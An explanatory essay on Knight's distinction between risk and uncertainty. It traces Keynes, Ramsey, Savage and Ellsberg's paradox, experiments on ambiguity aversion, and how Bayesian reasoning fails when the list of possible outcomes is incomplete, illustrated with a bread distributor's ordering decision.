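# Risk and Knightian uncertainty: reasoning and deciding when the possible outcomes cannot all be listed

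## What Knight meant by risk and uncertainty

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can reduce to known odds. It is named after Frank Knight, an American economist who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Risk is uncertainty where people know the odds or can work them out from records, as with dice, lotteries and life insurance. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued since 1921 over whether the distinction holds. Bayesians maintain that a reasonable person can assign a probability to anything that matters to a decision, so all uncertainty is, for practical purposes, risk. Their opponents reply that in many decisions people have no defensible way to choose a probability, and that in some they cannot even list everything that might happen. The standard rule for choosing well weights each possible outcome by its probability, so using it requires a complete list of outcomes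 and a probability for each.

### Three kinds of probability judgement

People use the word "probability" for several different things. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorted them by how similar the cases each judgement is based on are to one another.

A priori probability applies to games of chance. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that it will show a six one time in six, and Knight thought it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. The throws are identical except for factors that nobody can determine.

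Statistical probability comes from counting. Insurers can't calculate from principles the chance that a particular building will burn down this year, so they count the fires among many similar buildings. Because the buildings are never quite alike, insurers divide them into narrower groups and adjust the rate for a building that looks safer or more dangerous than its group.

Knight called his third category estimates, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer measures what he can, does some sums, and forms an opinion about how the extension will turn out. He also judges how far to trust that opinion, perhaps as a fraction such as "two chances in three". Knight insisted that these are two separate judgements, and that the fraction only looks like a probability, because there are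 too few similar cases to calculate one from.

The categories have no sharp boundaries between them, because even an estimate has some rough statistics behind it. Someone could work out what share of past factory extensions succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manager acting on the answer. He took more seriously the idea of grouping cases by person, and seeing how often someone's past judgements on all sorts of questions were right. People do this informally whenever they hire someone for good judgement.

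Knight proposed the terms still used for the two ends of this scale. He reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind and called the measurable kind "risk", since a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

### Why risk cannot explain profit

Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. By profit he meant what remains after a business has paid for everything it uses, including the going return on land, labour and capital. In the theory of perfect competition nothing remains, because whenever a product sells for more than it costs, rivals enter the market until the gap closes. Actual firms nevertheless make profits and losses, and some economists had explained profit as a reward for bearing risk.

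Knight objected that known odds yield no profit, however large the losses, and he illustrated this with an example from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt. Some champagne bottles burst before anyone can sell them. No producer knows which ones will burst, but the proportion barely changes. If, say, one in twenty bursts, the producer prices nineteen bottles to cover the cost of twenty, and so does every competitor. Customers then pay for breakage as they pay for glass or labour, and competition leaves the producer no profit from it. The owner of a single building cannot average out fire losses this way, but an insurance company can do so across thousands of owners, charging each a fixed premium.

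The factory extension is different because nobody can pool it with enough similar ventures. The entrepreneur hires workers and buys materials at rates that are fixed in advance and reflect what people expect, then sells the product later at a price nobody could foresee. The difference between revenue and costs is profit or loss. Knight held that this "true uncertainty" about the outcome accounts for "the peculiar income of the entrepreneur".

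Knight conceded that when a person faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct. They express their degree of confidence as a fraction and regard it as they would any other odds. On this account, the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters far more in markets, where people can pool risks but not uncertainties, than in one person's single choice.

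### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a related view through logic in the same year. He took probability to be a relation between evidence and a conclusion, namely the degree of belief that the evidence justifies having in the conclusion. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) argued that some of these degrees have no number. Most earlier writers had assumed that every degree has one, even if nobody can find it.

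Keynes argued that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. He thought that when a walker sees a high barometer and black clouds, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not, and the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In another of his examples, three scientists each test a generalisation. The first runs the most experiments, the second varies the conditions most carefully, and the third tests the broadest claim. Keynes saw no common scale for comparing how well the three generalisations are supported. Ranking is possible in some cases, such as when one body of evidence contains everything in another plus one more favourable fact.

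Insurers put a number on almost anything, but the number need not be an estimate of probability. Keynes illustrated this with the rates at Lloyd's of London for the American presidential election of 1912. On 23 August underwriters were charging 60 per cent to insure against a win by Woodrow Wilson, 30 per cent against William Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. The figures add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal cover against all three would keep 10 per cent whichever of them won, without needing a reasoned view of their chances.

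Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) applied the idea to investment in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book on the causes of unemployment. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the social position of wealthy people in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters, and that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability. He considered roulette not uncertain in this sense, and life expectancy only slightly so.

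Keynes described how people act despite this uncertainty. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, treat current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and copy everyone else. Opinions with so little basis can change suddenly, which was a large part of his explanation for why investment swings so widely. The economist Sheila Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as holding that, in contrast to standard theory, knowledge is uncertain in general and quantifiable risk is the special case. Knight drew the line between risk and uncertainty where the supply of similar cases runs out, whereas Keynes drew it where the evidence no longer supports a number, which can happen even with a question as ordinary as whether it will rain.

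### States, acts and expected utility

The reply to both men depends on a way of writing down decisions that became standard after the Second World War. In *The Measurement of Belief*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes gives the example of a bread distributor who must order loaves before knowing whether it will rain.

| State | Order 700 loaves | Order 800 loaves | Order 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
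| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

Each column is an act the distributor can choose, and each row is a state. A state is one way the world might be, described in enough detail to determine the result of every available act. The state space is the list of all the states the distributor considers. Each cell holds the result of that column's act in that row's state.

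The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Utility is a number for how much the person values a result, measured here in dollars. If the chance of rain is 0.3, ordering 900 loaves has an expected utility of 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 26.50, or 23.65. Ordering 800 gives 22.50 and ordering 700 gives 21, so the distributor should order 900. Ordering 800 is best only when the chance of rain is between about 0.56 and 0.6, and above 0.6 ordering 700 is best.

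Two more terms complete the apparatus:

- A prior is the probability distribution an agent holds before seeing the evidence at hand.
- Bayes' rule gives the revised figure: P(state given evidence) = P(evidence given state) × P(state) ÷ P(evidence).

Suppose the distributor's prior probability of rain is 0.3, and the barometer falls before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. After seeing it fall, the distributor should put the chance of rain at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and cut the order from 900 loaves to 700.

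### Probability as belief shown in choice

All of this takes the 0.3 for granted. Keynes would have asked what evidence justified it. In *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) said he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that nobody else could either, since people agree so little about what they are. He proposed instead to measure the strength of a belief by how far its holder would act on it.

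His illustration is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one road is the right one. The traveller sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields. Is it worth walking over to ask? Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f(d)* the trouble of a detour of *d* yards. A traveller who believes to degree *p* that the road is right expects *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* from pressing on, and *r* − *f(d)* from asking. These are equal when *f(d)* = (1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*). So if *d* is the longest detour the traveller would just be willing to make, the degree of belief is

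*p* = 1 − *f(d)* / (*r* − *w*).

If the wrong destination is 10 units worse than the right one and the traveller will accept at most 3 units of trouble to check, *p* is 0.7, even if the traveller has never thought of a number.

The example assumes that values already come in units. Ramsey then removed this assumption by considering choices between options of the form "this outcome if *p* is true, that outcome if it is false". From certain axioms about such choices, including that they are consistent with each other, he derived a scale of value and degrees of belief together, and proved that the degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Bets are a special case of these choices. Ramsey considered betting a sound but rough way to measure belief, because people like or dislike gambling, an extra pound means less to the rich, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's mind.

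In Italy Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view and defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which that person would bet on it. He showed that a person's odds rule out a guaranteed loss, whatever the combination of bets, if and only if they follow the rules of probability. The American statistician Leonard Savage then combined personal belief with the theory of utility. His 1954 book starts from a person's preferences among acts, as in the bread table, and sets out axioms for them. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution over the states. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits Savage with making a compelling case that people *should* choose this way. Savage himself was more measured. He meant the theory for what he called small worlds,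 and in the preface to a later edition of *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) he described personal probability as "a good key, and the best yet known" to the applications of the subject.

Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Econlib's short biography of Knight counts him among the founders of the Chicago school, which Friedman later helped to lead. By the 1960s Friedman was writing that he had left out the distinction because "I do not believe it is valid". He argued that people could be treated "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The British economist John Kay quotes both remarks and argues in *Radical uncertainty* that a good deal of modern finance rests on them.

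In the bread example, one distributor gets the 0.3 from fifty years of weather records and another gets it from a glance at the sky. Both use it in the same calculation and order 900 loaves. If choices always reveal such a number, then Knight's distinction is only about where the number came from, and a theory of choice doesn't need it.

That is a good argument against the view that people in Knight's third category have no probabilities at all. It is weaker against Knight himself, who had already granted that the manufacturer ends up with a fraction and acts on it. Knight denied that the fraction measures anything outside the manufacturer's confidence, and a theorem about consistent choice does not refute this. The theorem also does not settle his question about markets. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia point out that the standard model with exact personal probabilities implies that people could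 in theory insure against every uncertainty, which Knight rejected. They also find that de Finetti allowed for a form of uncertainty within the subjective approach, so the founders of personal probability were less united against Knight than Friedman's remark suggests.

### Ambiguity and unawareness

In his account of profit, Knight wrote that a business can turn its losses into fixed costs "if only all the alternative possibilities are known" and the probability of each "can be accurately ascertained". Either condition can fail while the other holds, though later writers often treat them as one.

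Under risk, the agent can list the states and either knows their probabilities or has good support for them. Under ambiguity, the agent can list the states, but no single probability distribution over them has good support. Under unawareness, some relevant states are missing from the list. "Knightian uncertainty" now refers to both ambiguity and unawareness.

The bread distributor can face either problem. Suppose the business has just moved to a town with no weather records, so any chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7 seems defensible. This is ambiguity, because the table is still correct but the best order is 900 loaves at one end of the range and 700 at the other. Now suppose the weather records are excellent, but a flood closes the only road to the shops, which the distributor had never thought of. This is unawareness, because the table is incomplete and none of its six figures gives the result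 of ordering bread that cannot reach a customer.

Most economists who took up Knight's idea worked on ambiguity, which let them keep the table and Savage's general method and relax only the requirement for a single set of probabilities. A smaller group cared more about possibilities that nobody has yet imagined. The best known of them is the British economist G. L. S. Shackle.

Scholars still dispute which of the two Knight meant, and some say neither. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that he shared the modern view that people act as if they have subjective probabilities. On their reading, he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people take less care (moral hazard) or because the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy (adverse selection). Kay regards this as rewriting history.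 Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, studied Knight's unpublished papers as well as the book and found a theory with three parts: a world that is really undetermined, people who know only some of it, and their subjective beliefs about the rest. In their view, true uncertainty concerns what is possible or impossible, which brings it close to unawareness.

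Knight's text partly supports each reading. LeRoy and Singell can cite his concession about single decisions, but he most often attributed the failure of measurement to a lack of similar cases, which is a different obstacle from careless or self-selecting customers. His formal definition favours the ambiguity reading, since it depends on whether anyone knows "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances". Knight plainly mentions unawareness only once in that discussion, when he says that "for completeness" one should perhaps add occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. He does not develop the thought there.

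Readers disagree partly because Knight wrote unclearly. Bhide writes in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that even sympathetic readers call Knight's book murky, and LeRoy and Singell admit some sympathy for those who conclude that Knight "simply had no very clear idea of what he was talking about". The most likely reading is that he usually meant ambiguity, and that he noticed unawareness but did not develop a theory of it.

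## Deciding whether a single probability will do

The bread distributor in the town with no weather records has listed every state that matters but can defend any chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. Bayesians would tell the distributor to choose one number and use it, however weak the evidence. Their critics think that a single number leaves out how weak the evidence is, and that a sensible person may take that weakness into account when choosing.

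### The case for a single number

The best-known Bayesian argument is about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the distributor would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow, and $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells the distributor both tickets collects $115 and pays out $100, so the distributor loses $15 in any weather. The distributor can also lose money by setting prices too low. If the distributor would sell the same tickets for $40 and $45, the bookmaker buys both for $85 and collects $100. Only prices that add up to $100 are safe, such as $60 and $40, and these correspond to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

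The argument assumes that the distributor will buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Without that assumption, the distributor could offer to buy either ticket for up to $30 and to sell either for $70 or more. Anyone who sold the distributor both tickets would receive $60 and pay out $100, and anyone who bought both would pay $140 for $100. The distributor is therefore safe from a sure loss without having a single probability of rain. Bayesians can reply that such a distributor could turn down a rain ticket at $35 in the morning and a dry-weather ticket at $35 in the afternoon, and so miss a certain profit of $30. But a distributor who knew that both offers were coming would take them.

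Savage's argument, which involves no bookmaker, rests mainly on the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a distributor can order 700 or 900 loaves, and a strike would close the shops and make both orders lose the same amount. If the distributor would order 900 knowing there would be no strike, they should order 900 without waiting to find out. Savage wrote that hardly any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

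He combined it with the assumptions that people can rank all their options consistently and never choose an act that does worse in some states and better in none. He also assumed that people who would rather stake a small prize on rain than on a win for the local team would stake a large prize the same way. Anyone who meets these conditions reveals which events they think more likely by choosing which to bet on, and a few further assumptions turn this ranking of events into exact probabilities.

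Bayesians add that people act on odds even when they refuse to state them. The distributor has to order some number of loaves, and one who orders 900 while insisting that the chance of rain is unknowable is still acting as if it were below about 0.56, since above that 800 would be the better order. Refusing to state the chance also leaves colleagues with no number to check against the evidence.

Shackle, the economist most interested in unimagined possibilities, thought that probabilities could not tell us the outcome of even a single roll of a die. He described two cricket captains who agree that Australia will bat first if a die shows a one and that England will otherwise. He thought the only possible answer to who would bat first was "We do not know". The American economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that most people could do better by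 betting on England and offering good odds.

A single choice shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. Ellsberg pointed out that someone who doesn't mind whether they bet on heads or tails may not think the two equally likely. They may be looking only at the worst result of each bet, which is the same for both. An observer can work out a person's probabilities only from many choices that are consistent with one another, so the Bayesian case depends on whether people's choices are consistent and whether they ought to be.

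### The same number from ignorance and from evidence

Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in an unknown ratio. Someone with no reason to favour either colour will give red a probability of 0.5 for both urns, although only the first figure comes from a count.

Savage noted that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that his theory could not make this idea any less vague. Ellsberg called the quality missing from the theory "ambiguity", the name it still has. He said that it depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the sources agree.

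Bayesians answer that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone draws two balls from each urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and all of them are red. The probability of red in the known urn stays at 0.5. Someone who initially treated all 101 possible mixtures in the unknown urn as equally likely should now give red a probability of about 0.75. A Bayesian can therefore track how firm a probability is by using a distribution over the possible mixtures. But for a single bet, a Bayesian counts only the average, which is 0.5 for both urns before any draws. The two sides disagree about whether anything else should count.

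Critics also ask where the equal chances came from. The principle of indifference tells people to give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour any of them, but the answer depends on how they describe the possibilities. Suppose a van is bringing flour from 60 miles away and will take between one and two hours. If all journey times in that range are equally likely, the chance that it arrives within 90 minutes is one half. If all average speeds between 30 and 60 miles per hour are equally likely instead, the chance is two thirds, because the van must average at least 40 miles per hour to arrive in that time.

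- If every journey time is equally likely, the chance is 30 minutes out of 60, or 1/2.
- The van must average between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and it arrives within 90 minutes if it averages at least 40. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 20 out of 30, or 2/3.

Nothing the distributor knows favours one description over the other. The same problem arises with the unknown urn. The probability of 0.75 came from treating every mixture as equally likely. If each ball is instead equally likely to be red or black, independently of the rest, the two red draws raise the probability of red only to about 0.51.

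Bayesians don't have to use the principle of indifference. Ramsey and Savage required only that a person's choices be consistent, which leaves the choice of prior to the individual. But then two careful people with the same evidence can put the probability of the same event at 0.3 and 0.7, and the theory gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other urn tests the sure-thing principle directly. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random. People choose between acts I and II, and then between III and IV.

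| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. They do so because the chance of winning is known for act I (1/3) and act IV (2/3), but could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for act II and from 1/3 to 1 for act III.

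No probability distribution fits both choices. Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities of red, black and yellow. For someone who maximises expected utility:

- preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*;
- preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so that *b* > *r*.

These contradict each other whatever the value of *y* and however much the person values $100. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. Acts I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and acts III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, so the yellow column should not affect either choice. Without that column, the two pairs of acts are identical.

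Ellsberg put the problem to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment, and asked them to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa broke them, felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem. Others broke them and, after reflection, still wanted to, including Savage himself "when last tested by me", as Ellsberg put it. Nobody can work out probabilities for black and yellow from choices that break the axioms in this way, so these choices are a direct counterexample to the claim that choices always reveal probabilities.

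They also count against Knight, who had described almost the same comparison. He thought that in practice a person who didn't know the mixture in an urn would have to act as if the chances were equal.

### Later experiments

Economists have since repeated the experiment many times. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collected 40 studies, in which the share of participants who were ambiguity-averse (preferred the known odds) ranged from 8 to 93 per cent and averaged 56.6. Some of these people may have had no real preference. Anyone who thinks black and red equally likely loses nothing by picking red, and may use the known number to break the tie. In the studies that ruled this out, for example by making the unknown bet slightly more valuable, the average was 51.2 per cent.

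The method of payment can lower the measured rate of ambiguity aversion. Many experimenters ask for several choices and pay for one at random, which lets participants treat the whole session as one gamble in which the unknown odds partly cancel out. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, concluded that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants had done this and so appeared neutral to ambiguity.

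What goes wrong, if anything does? An experiment by Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, points to arithmetic. Participants bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Each urn held ten balls:

- Urn 1 held five red and five black.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- Urn 3 held a number of red balls that the experimenter would decide by drawing one of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10.
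- Urn 4 held either ten red balls or ten black ones, with equal chances.

Urns 3 and 4 are compound lotteries, in which one chance event sets the odds for another. Combining the chances from both stages shows that a bet on either urn wins half the time, just like a bet on urn 1. Economists call this calculation reducing the compound lottery. Someone who does it should put the same price on bets on urns 1, 3 and 4.

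Halevy tested 104 people with prizes of $2 and another 38 with prizes of $20. Only 23 of the 142 gave the same price to all three urns whose odds could be calculated, and 22 of those also gave that price to the unknown urn. Among the other 119, only 6 priced the unknown urn the same as urn 1. So almost everyone who priced the unknown urn differently had also given different prices to bets with the same calculable odds. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce compound lotteries seemed to underlie the Ellsberg paradox. Seventeen people had priced every bet at half the prize, perhaps because it was an obvious number to pick, but the link remained when Halevy left them out.

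Later work found a weaker link between ambiguity neutrality and reducing compound lotteries. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido reported that most of their ambiguity-neutral participants failed to reduce them. Almost a quarter of the participants who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of these came from the more mathematically trained part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) describes an experiment on students and policy makers, most of whom reduced compound lotteries correctly when the known odds were simple enough. Bad arithmetic probably explains some ambiguity aversion, but not among people who reduce compound lotteries correctly.

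*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent challenge. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts. Each account paid out in one of three states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. Another 168 people did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3.

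Dembo and colleagues gave each person a score for how closely their choices matched expected utility. A score of 0.9 means, roughly, that the person wasted up to a tenth of the budget through inconsistent choices. Scores were very similar in the group that knew the odds and the group that didn't. Neither group followed expected utility very well. With unknown odds, nobody fitted it perfectly, and only 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9. Much of what earlier studies recorded as ambiguity aversion may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

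Some ambiguity aversion seems to be real. A model with ambiguity aversion described 42.9 per cent of the participants better than a single-distribution model did, even though the latter did not require them to maximise expected utility. The single-distribution model was the better description of another 44.8 per cent.

The wording of the question also affects how many people appear ambiguity averse. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), only 6.4 per cent of participants were ambiguity averse when asked how strongly they disbelieved each outcome. The task was simpler than Ellsberg's, which may explain part of the difference. Still, ambiguity aversion is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people think if it shrinks this much when the question changes.

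### An error or a reasonable policy?

A Bayesian can turn the common pair of choices into a certain loss. Suppose someone holds acts II and III, both settled by the same draw, and pays $1 to exchange II for I and another $1 to exchange III for IV. Acts II and III together pay $100 whichever colour is drawn, and so do acts I and IV, so the person has lost $2. Someone who considered both exchanges together would see this and refuse, so only people who judge each bet separately lose money this way. In practice, though, most bets are offered separately.

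*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, disputes the claim that anyone who departs from expected utility becomes a "money pump". It challenges the independence axiom, which is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for known odds, and argues that people who drop only this axiom can still rank their options and choose consistently.

Raiffa had a different objection, which was that tossing a coin can remove the ambiguity. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) based an experiment on it in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow. A bet on white wins 49 per cent of the time. Raiffa's alternative is to toss a coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If a fraction *g* of the balls in the second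 urn is green, this wins with probability ½*g* + ½(1 − *g*), which is ½ whatever *g* is, and so better than the chance of winning on white.

Some participants could choose the coin bet directly, with the experimenters tossing the coin. Others could choose only among the three colours. Before choosing, some people in each group watched two short videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whatever the colour of the ball. The other explained that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the chance of winning. Each figure below is based on 54 to 60 people.

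| | Chose white without videos | Chose white after both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin bet not on offer | 45% | 58% |
| Coin bet on offer | 37% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues found that explaining the problem without adding new facts changed what people chose, and concluded that many had not understood it at first. They also concluded that people moved away from white once they understood the problem if the coin bet was plainly better, but not if no coin bet was offered. On this view, many people endorse ambiguity aversion on reflection, as Ellsberg had said.

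The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent could easily be due to chance, and the fall from 37 to 23 is only borderline significant. When people without the coin option watched only the video in favour of the coin, 27 per cent chose white. What people endorse on reflection seems to depend partly on which arguments they have just heard.

Researchers have asked more directly whether people regard breaking an axiom as a mistake, but only when the odds are known. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms. In a modified version of the experiment, reported in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), about a quarter of participants clearly broke an axiom, and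 nearly 70 per cent of these violations were deliberate.

Ambiguity aversion also has a practical defence. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that in most Ellsberg experiments somebody knows what is in the urn. People may have learned to be wary of bets against someone better informed, which is sensible when buying a used car, and the habit does little harm in these experiments. Oechssler and Roomets tested whether this wariness fully explains ambiguity aversion. They had participants hammer nails into a board, dropped rubber balls through the nails, and let the balls' paths determine the mixture of colours, so that not even the experimenters could know it. About 40 per cent of participants were still ambiguity averse, roughly the same share as when a person might have chosen the mixture.

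People prefer known odds for different reasons. Some have miscalculated and would agree if someone showed them the mistake. Others understand the problem and still prefer known odds. No experiment can prove this second group wrong, because they disagree with Savage about whether the quality of evidence should itself matter to a choice.

### A matter of degree

Another response is that risk and ambiguity lie on a continuum rather than in separate categories. *Risk and uncertainty: A false dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people never know a probability perfectly but are never completely ignorant of it either. Even a die that looks fair may be slightly worn. And anyone asked how many people a new virus will kill would think a figure below one million more likely than one above one trillion, which is more people than exist. The post concludes that people should use whatever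 probabilities they have.

Dominic Roser, who has written about climate policy, compares throwing away a poorly supported probability to a pilot with weak eyesight deciding to fly with eyes closed. He also gives an example against always avoiding unknown odds. Suppose one urn has 1 per cent winning tickets and another has an unknown share. Someone who always took the known odds would have to draw from the first urn, which few people would want to do.

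In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, Nate Soares also defends the Bayesian view, against an opponent who judges each act by its lowest expected utility across a range of probabilities. He describes two imaginary Bayesians who avoid ambiguous bets, so avoiding them does not show that someone lacks a single probability distribution. For example, a Bayesian might suspect that someone will rig the urn after seeing the bet, and so think black is less likely to be drawn if they bet on it. Ellsberg's contradiction doesn't arise for this bettor, because it depends on the urn's contents staying the same whatever anyone bets on.

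Evidence comes in degrees, as the continuum view holds, but some evidence may not be enough to settle on a single distribution. In the three-colour urn, knowing that a third of the balls are red rules out most distributions but still allows the probability of black to be anything from 0 to 2/3. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?*, which argues against the Bayesian view, distinguishes doubting that 0.45 is exactly right from suspending judgement about which of two events is more likely. Only the second conflicts with having a single distribution.

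The size of the problem matters too. According to a LessWrong comment under the title *Explaining Knightianism on one foot*, the arguments for Bayesian reasoning are strongest for small, finite problems and for agents with plenty of capacity to think. Savage might have agreed, since he meant his theory for small worlds.

### Checking whether the number matters

In many decisions the dispute makes no difference, and a short calculation shows which ones. Suppose act A yields 100 units of utility if some event happens and nothing otherwise, while act B yields 40 for certain. If the probability of the event is *p*, A has an expected utility of 100*p*, so it is better than B when *p* is above 0.4 and worse when *p* is below 0.4.

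Now take the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence can support.

| Defensible range | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 to 70 | 40 | A is better throughout |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 20 to 70 | 40 | Depends on the probability |

With a range of 0.5 to 0.7, a Bayesian who settles on 0.6 and a critic who refuses to choose a single figure will both choose A, so there is no point in arguing about the exact figure or paying to find it out. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, they may disagree. A Bayesian whose best estimate is 0.45 still chooses A, but the critic will say that the evidence supports 0.35 just as well, and that 0.35 favours B.

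The agent can then look for evidence that would move the whole range to one side of 0.4. Evidence that narrows the range from 0.2–0.7 to 0.3–0.6 doesn't help with this choice, because the range still includes 0.4. If the agent can't get evidence that moves the whole range to one side, it needs either a reason to trust one number or a decision rule that works with a credal set, the set of probability distributions it treats as permissible.

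The test is unreliable if the range is wrong, and an overconfident person will draw it too narrowly and wrongly conclude that the choice is settled. It therefore makes sense to start from the threshold and ask what would have to be true for the probability to fall on the other side. The bread distributor's range of 0.3 to 0.7 includes both points where the best order changes, 0.56 and 0.6. If a few weeks of weather records brought the top of the range down to 0.5, the best order would be 900, even if the distributor still couldn't say whether the chance of rain was 0.3 or 0.5.

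## Checking whether the list of possibilities is complete

Replacing one probability with a range does not help the bread distributor if the table has no row for a flood. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that many theorists who reject the single prior still assume a complete list of states.

### Small worlds

Savage explained the limits of his theory with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking before leaping means considering every act and every state in advance and choosing a plan that covers them all. At the extreme, a person would choose one plan for the rest of their life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore used the proverbs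 to define a small world as one where people can always look before they leap, and a large world as one where they have to cross some bridges when they come to them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that the theory works only in small worlds because of where priors come from. Savage's axioms require consistency but not accuracy. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to begin with gut feelings, work out what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, and revise their feelings wherever the answers conflicted. Someone who has arrived at a prior this way can safely apply Bayes' rule when news arrives, because they have already considered that news.

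In a large world, nobody can explore the implications of everything that might happen. When something happens whose implications a person never explored, they may have good reason to rethink their beliefs from the start, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover that. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that speeds close to the speed of light don't simply add up. Binmore does not object to Bayesian statistics where similar priors have worked well in similar cases, only to the claim that it is the only rational way to make any decision. He compares that claim to using flat geometry on a round earth, which works for a field but not for a continent.

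Binmore's large worlds contain two different problems. A chess player can know every rule, so the list of possible games is fixed, but it is far too long to think through. A faster computer would help with that. It would not help the distributor who never thought of a flood, because the flood is not in either of the two rows the computer would process.

### Learning when the truth is not on the list

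Bayesians might hope that evidence will eventually expose a bad list. Bayes' rule on its own does not do this. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.6. The real probability is 0.4. The agent starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or ½. After 400 heads and 600 tails, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

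3⁴⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 17 billion to 1.

The agent has followed the rule exactly and is now almost certain of something false. More data made the error worse. After 100 tosses with 40 heads, the odds were only about 10 to 1. The conclusion is also fragile, because with 380 heads instead of 400, the odds would be about 215,000 to 1 in favour of 0.2.

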